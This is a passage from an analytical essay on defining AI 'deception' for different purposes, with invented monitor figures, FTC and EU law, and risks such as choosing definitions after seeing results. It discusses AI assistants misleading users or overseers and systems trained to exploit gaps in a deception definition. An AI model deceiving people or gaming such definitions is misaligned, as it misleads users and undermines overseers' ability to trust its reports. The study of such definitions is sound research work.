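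*(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that calling a careful philosophical debate merely verbal is a severe charge with a heavy burden of proof. This is a good reason to ask both sides what they expect to happen before deciding that no substantive disagreement remains, since failing to find one may only mean that nobody looked very hard.

Even a purely verbal dispute can matter. Chalmers's examples include disputes over contracts, laws and loaded words such as "torture". "Deception" is loaded too. Two engineers who agree on every fact about an assistant still have to decide whether to tell customers that it deceives people.

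### Which mistake each use can least afford

Chalmers recommends that instead of asking "What is X?", we ask what role we want X to play and then look for whatever can play it. A definition of deception could play at least four roles, and a mistake that is tolerable in one can be disastrous in another.

| Use | Worst mistake | Suitable definition |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteeing that a system never misleads | Passing a system that misleads | Based on effects, with no requirement of intent |
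| Assigning blame | Accusing someone who was honestly mistaken | Requires knowledge and intent |
| Training a detector | Labelling something else as deception | Based on internal states, with unclear cases left out |
| Forecasting danger | Overlooking an ability that will matter later | Whichever best predicts later harm |

For a guarantee, the 2022 definition by Ward and colleagues has the right aim but needs repairs. It should classify the honest submarine with a noisy channel as not deceptive, and a bluff as deceptive even if the signaller could also pay a tribute.

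Someone assigning blame needs instead to avoid treating honest mistakes as deception. The 2023 definition is closer to what they need, but it can still count as deceptive a signaller that sincerely misjudges its own strength and always defends. They would have to add a better test of what the signaller believed.

A detector learns whatever its positive examples have in common. If those include lies, habits and honest errors, it may learn only to recognise false statements. Researchers building a detector can leave doubtful episodes out of the training data, unlike an investigator who has to decide every case. They also have to know where in the model to look, and Thormann argues that a definition in terms of internal states helps because it specifies which states to search for.

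A forecaster cares less about what a system has done than about what it could do in new circumstances. Thormann's definition of strategic deception requires that the target be misled, but Thormann allows that a system that tries and fails has *attempted* strategic deception. For forecasting, a failed attempt may be as informative as a successful one, because the next target could be less careful. A forecaster should also compare how well internal states and past effects predict harm, and use whichever is more accurate.

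Similar choices arise for agency. An auditor can use MEG or the Bayesian comparison to predict what a system will do under present conditions. But both can give a high score to a fixed rule that would fail if conditions changed. The adaptation test is more relevant if the auditor needs to know whether the system would find another route to its goal when the usual one is blocked.

### An example with invented figures

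Suppose a monitor flags 20 episodes in which a company's assistant left a user with a false belief. In 6 episodes the assistant intended the false belief, in 10 it was a side effect of something else the assistant was rewarded for, and in 4 the assistant was honestly mistaken. A broad definition based on effects covers all 20 episodes, while a narrow one that requires intent covers only the first 6.

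| Episodes the company wants to catch | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 that are not honest mistakes | 4 false alarms, no misses | No false alarms, 10 misses |
| Only the 6 intended ones | 14 false alarms, no misses | No false alarms, no misses |

Let F be the loss from each false alarm and M the loss from each miss. If the company wants to catch all 16, the total loss is 4F under the broad definition and 10M under the narrow one, so the broad definition is better unless F is more than 2.5 times M. If only the 6 matter, the narrow definition is better whatever the values of F and M.

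The result for the 6 assumes that the company can recognise intent perfectly. Suppose its test finds only 4 of the 6 and wrongly includes one of the side effects. The narrow definition's errors then total F + 2M, against 14F for the broad one, so the broad one is better if a miss is more than 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A definition that picks out exactly the right cases can therefore be the worse choice if people can't apply it reliably.

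Of the examples that the broad definition labels as deception for training a detector, only 30% are intended. The narrow definition with the imperfect test provides just 5 examples, but 4 of them (80%) are intended.

A third definition could cover exactly the 16 by excluding honest mistakes without requiring intent. The annotation rules in AgentDecept come close to this. These counts omit any misleading episodes the monitor didn't flag, so the company should also check a random sample of unflagged episodes.

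### How the law chooses

Lawmakers and regulators have already had to choose, and they have chosen differently for different purposes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers in the United States. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set out three conditions:

- There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers.
- A consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would be misled.
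- The matter is "material", meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

None of these conditions requires intent, or even that anyone has been misled. Intent matters only as evidence. For example, if a seller meant an advertisement to carry a certain message, the FTC presumes that reading it that way is reasonable.

The reasonable consumer standard limits this broad definition. In the FTC's example, a bakery does not deceive a buyer who thinks that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a practice can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers.

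The FTC also has a rule about omissions that would help with SmartVault. An omission is deceptive only if it makes a claim, or something consumers reasonably expect, misleading. It is not enough that consumers would benefit from the information. Offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose, so a company that sold the SmartVault AI as a way to check on a diamond would probably be deceiving its customers. A bank would not be deceiving callers if its assistant refused to reveal someone else's balance, because no reasonable caller expects to hear it.

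The statement also bears on the case of Michael, who assured Gertrude that a bridge was safe when he had no idea whether it was. According to the FTC, most advertisements that make objective claims imply that the advertiser has grounds for them. If the advertiser has none, the consumer gets a false impression about the grounds, and the advertisement is deceptive. By the same reasoning, Michael would give Gertrude the false belief that he had grounds for his assurance, even if the bridge turned out to be safe.

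Fraud is narrower. In the United States, for example, criminal fraud requires an intent to defraud. The difference suits the purpose of each law. An FTC case often ends with an order to stop the practice, which protects consumers whether or not the company meant to deceive them. A fraud conviction can send someone to prison, so a false accusation does far more harm.

The European Union's AI Act combines the two approaches. As adopted in 2024, Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques with the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The effect alone can therefore be enough, although lawyers could argue about whether "purposefully" applies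 to deceptive techniques as well as manipulative ones. The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases that the FTC's standard would cover.

A draft of the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply the American standard to how companies design AI models. It appeared in July, and the Federal Register still listed it as proposed at the end of August. When the FTC (2026) announced the draft, it explained that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort a system's outputs to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives. The law firm Steptoe reads the draft as covering companies that *intentionally* steer outputs away from what consumers reasonably expect, even if they do so to comply with a state law. The relevant intention is the company's, so nobody has to find out what the model intended. A company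 could also intend to steer outputs without intending to mislead anyone.

The State Attorneys General (2026), the chief consumer protection officials of their states, urged the FTC not to adopt the draft, objecting that it assumes AI outputs are inherently neutral and reliable. If they have read it correctly, this dispute passes Chalmers's test for a real disagreement, because the two sides would still disagree about the outputs without using the word "deceptive".

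Other laws may set different limits for autonomous systems. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan argues that companies are liable under consumer protection law for what their AI agents do, but that criminal hacking laws may not cover as much of that conduct.

### Five ways to proceed

The simplest option is to adopt one definition. Everyone then knows what a result means, and researchers can compare systems and build on each other's theorems. This works well for a single test with a single purpose. But people may reuse the definition for another purpose. For example, a newspaper might present the result of an auditor's broad screening as an accusation.

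Splitting the term avoids this. In 2022 Ward and colleagues suggested separating intentional deception from influence that is only a side effect. The company with 20 flagged episodes could report 6 cases of intentional deception, 10 of misleading side effects and 4 of honest error. Engineers could then see what to fix, since a side effect may require only a different reward. But readers may still add up the categories or quote just the smallest, and every new term makes the report harder to follow.

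A third approach is to review every episode that meets either definition, but accuse only when an episode meets both. In the invented example, the company would review 20 episodes and accuse the assistant of deception in 6. This suits organisations that must not miss anything but also must not make false accusations. It works only if the narrow definition falls entirely within the broad one, which is not true of the two definitions by Ward and colleagues. The bluff with an unused tribute meets the 2023 definition but not the 2022 one, so it would be reviewed but would not lead to an accusation. Meeting both definitions is also weak evidence of deception when they share a fault. Both of these, for example, would count a signaller as deceptive when it is sincerely wrong about its own strength.

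One could instead report a graded measure, such as regret or MEG, which preserves information that a yes or no would lose and lets readers set their own thresholds. However, anyone deciding whether to release a system still needs a threshold, and a total can hide important differences. For example, one episode with a regret of 10 and ten episodes with a regret of 1 each have the same total. Thormann also argues that the ability to deceive strategically is a difference in kind as well as degree. Reporting several scores would show more than a single number.

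The most cautious option is to rely only on results that hold under every surviving definition. Under the 2022 definition, the 2023 definition and the one based on task regret, nobody can deceive a target about a fact it sees. An engineer who installs a reliable camera in the vault can therefore promise that the AI won't deceive the overseer about the diamond, without choosing among them. Results like this are valuable but rare. The overseer often needs the AI because they can't observe the fact directly.

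### One concept or several

Chalmers thinks pluralism should be the default for most philosophical terms, because different properties will usually play different roles best. He allows exceptions when everyone associates a term with the same role, when one role matters much more than the others, or when a single property plays every role best.

A defender of a single concept of deception could appeal to any of these exceptions. If the main worry is that advanced AI will escape human control, forecasting danger might matter so much more than the other uses that the word "deception" should be reserved for the definition suited to it. Someone might also make the kind of progress on deception that mathematicians made on the concept of a limit. Chalmers considers their analysis real progress because they found out what kind of property they needed to characterise continuous functions and derivatives.

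There is also a practical case for a single concept. Customers who read a word in an advertisement won't look up which of five definitions the company used. If every laboratory defines "deception" differently, outsiders can't easily compare their results.

For now, the evidence favors pluralism, because no current definition suits all four uses. Requiring intent, for example, protects people from unfair blame but makes a guarantee weaker. Thormann argues for a demanding definition of *strategic* deception but does not want to legislate what "deceptive" means in a more minimal sense. The practical argument is still a good reason to agree on one definition for each use, and to tell the public in plain words which one a claim relies on.

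### How the choice goes wrong

The most obvious abuse is for developers to pick a definition after seeing the results, so that their own system passes. The company in the invented example could report 20, 16 or 6 episodes of deception without misstating any fact. This becomes easier as the number of definitions grows. If a bad system has a 20% chance of passing under each of five definitions, independently of the others, its chance of passing under at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. In practice the definitions overlap, so the chance would probably be lower, but still higher than 20%. Developers can guard against this by choosing a definition before the test, or by letting someone else choose.

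Developers can also train a system to satisfy the letter of a definition. Ward and colleagues reported in 2022 that they were working on a way to remove the incentive to deceive by constraining the AI's reward. Such a constraint can be no better than the definition behind it. If it used the 2022 definition, it would not constrain a bluffing signaller that could also pay a tribute. If developers penalised only intended deception, a system could still learn to confuse people as a side effect. One precaution is to reserve at least one definition for evaluation. If deception decreases by the training definition but not by the reserved one, the system has probably learned to exploit a gap in the training definition.

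A subtler mistake is to change the meaning of a word between a theorem and the conclusion drawn from it. A company could prove that its vault AI never engages in deception-2023, because the AI's reward doesn't depend on what the overseer guesses. If the company then advertises that the AI "cannot deceive you", customers will expect to know whether their diamond is safe, even though they may guess wrong half the time. Keeping the label "deception-2023" in the conclusion would show that the claim uses a technical definition rather than the ordinary meaning. If the label is too awkward for an advertisement, the company can describe what it proved, for example that the AI gains nothing from a wrong guess.

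### What to record

Other people can check a choice of definition only if they know what the definition was for and what results the alternatives would have given. A short record of both is enough. The entries below continue the invented example, for a company that chose the broad definition.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Use, and who chose the definition when | Screening before release; an outside auditor chose it on 1 March, before testing began |
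| Exact wording, with any settings | The user ends up with a false belief because of the assistant's answer; the comparison is with giving no answer |
| Boundaries of the system | The assistant with its prompt and tools, but not its training process |
| Test cases and disputed verdicts | Counts SmartVault if the user draws a false conclusion; also counts the mistaken umpire, which the company accepts for screening |
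| Costs assumed | A miss costs as much as a false alarm |
| Results under rejected definitions | 20 episodes under the broad definition, 16 without honest mistakes, 6 with intent |
| Reliability | Two reviewers disagreed about intent in 3 of the 20 episodes |
| Definitions used in training | None of those used in the test |
| Public claim | "We screened for answers that leave users with false beliefs", with the number found |

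The company should also publish the episodes, with private details removed. Someone who rejects all three definitions could then apply a fourth, and a reader who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm could redo the calculation.
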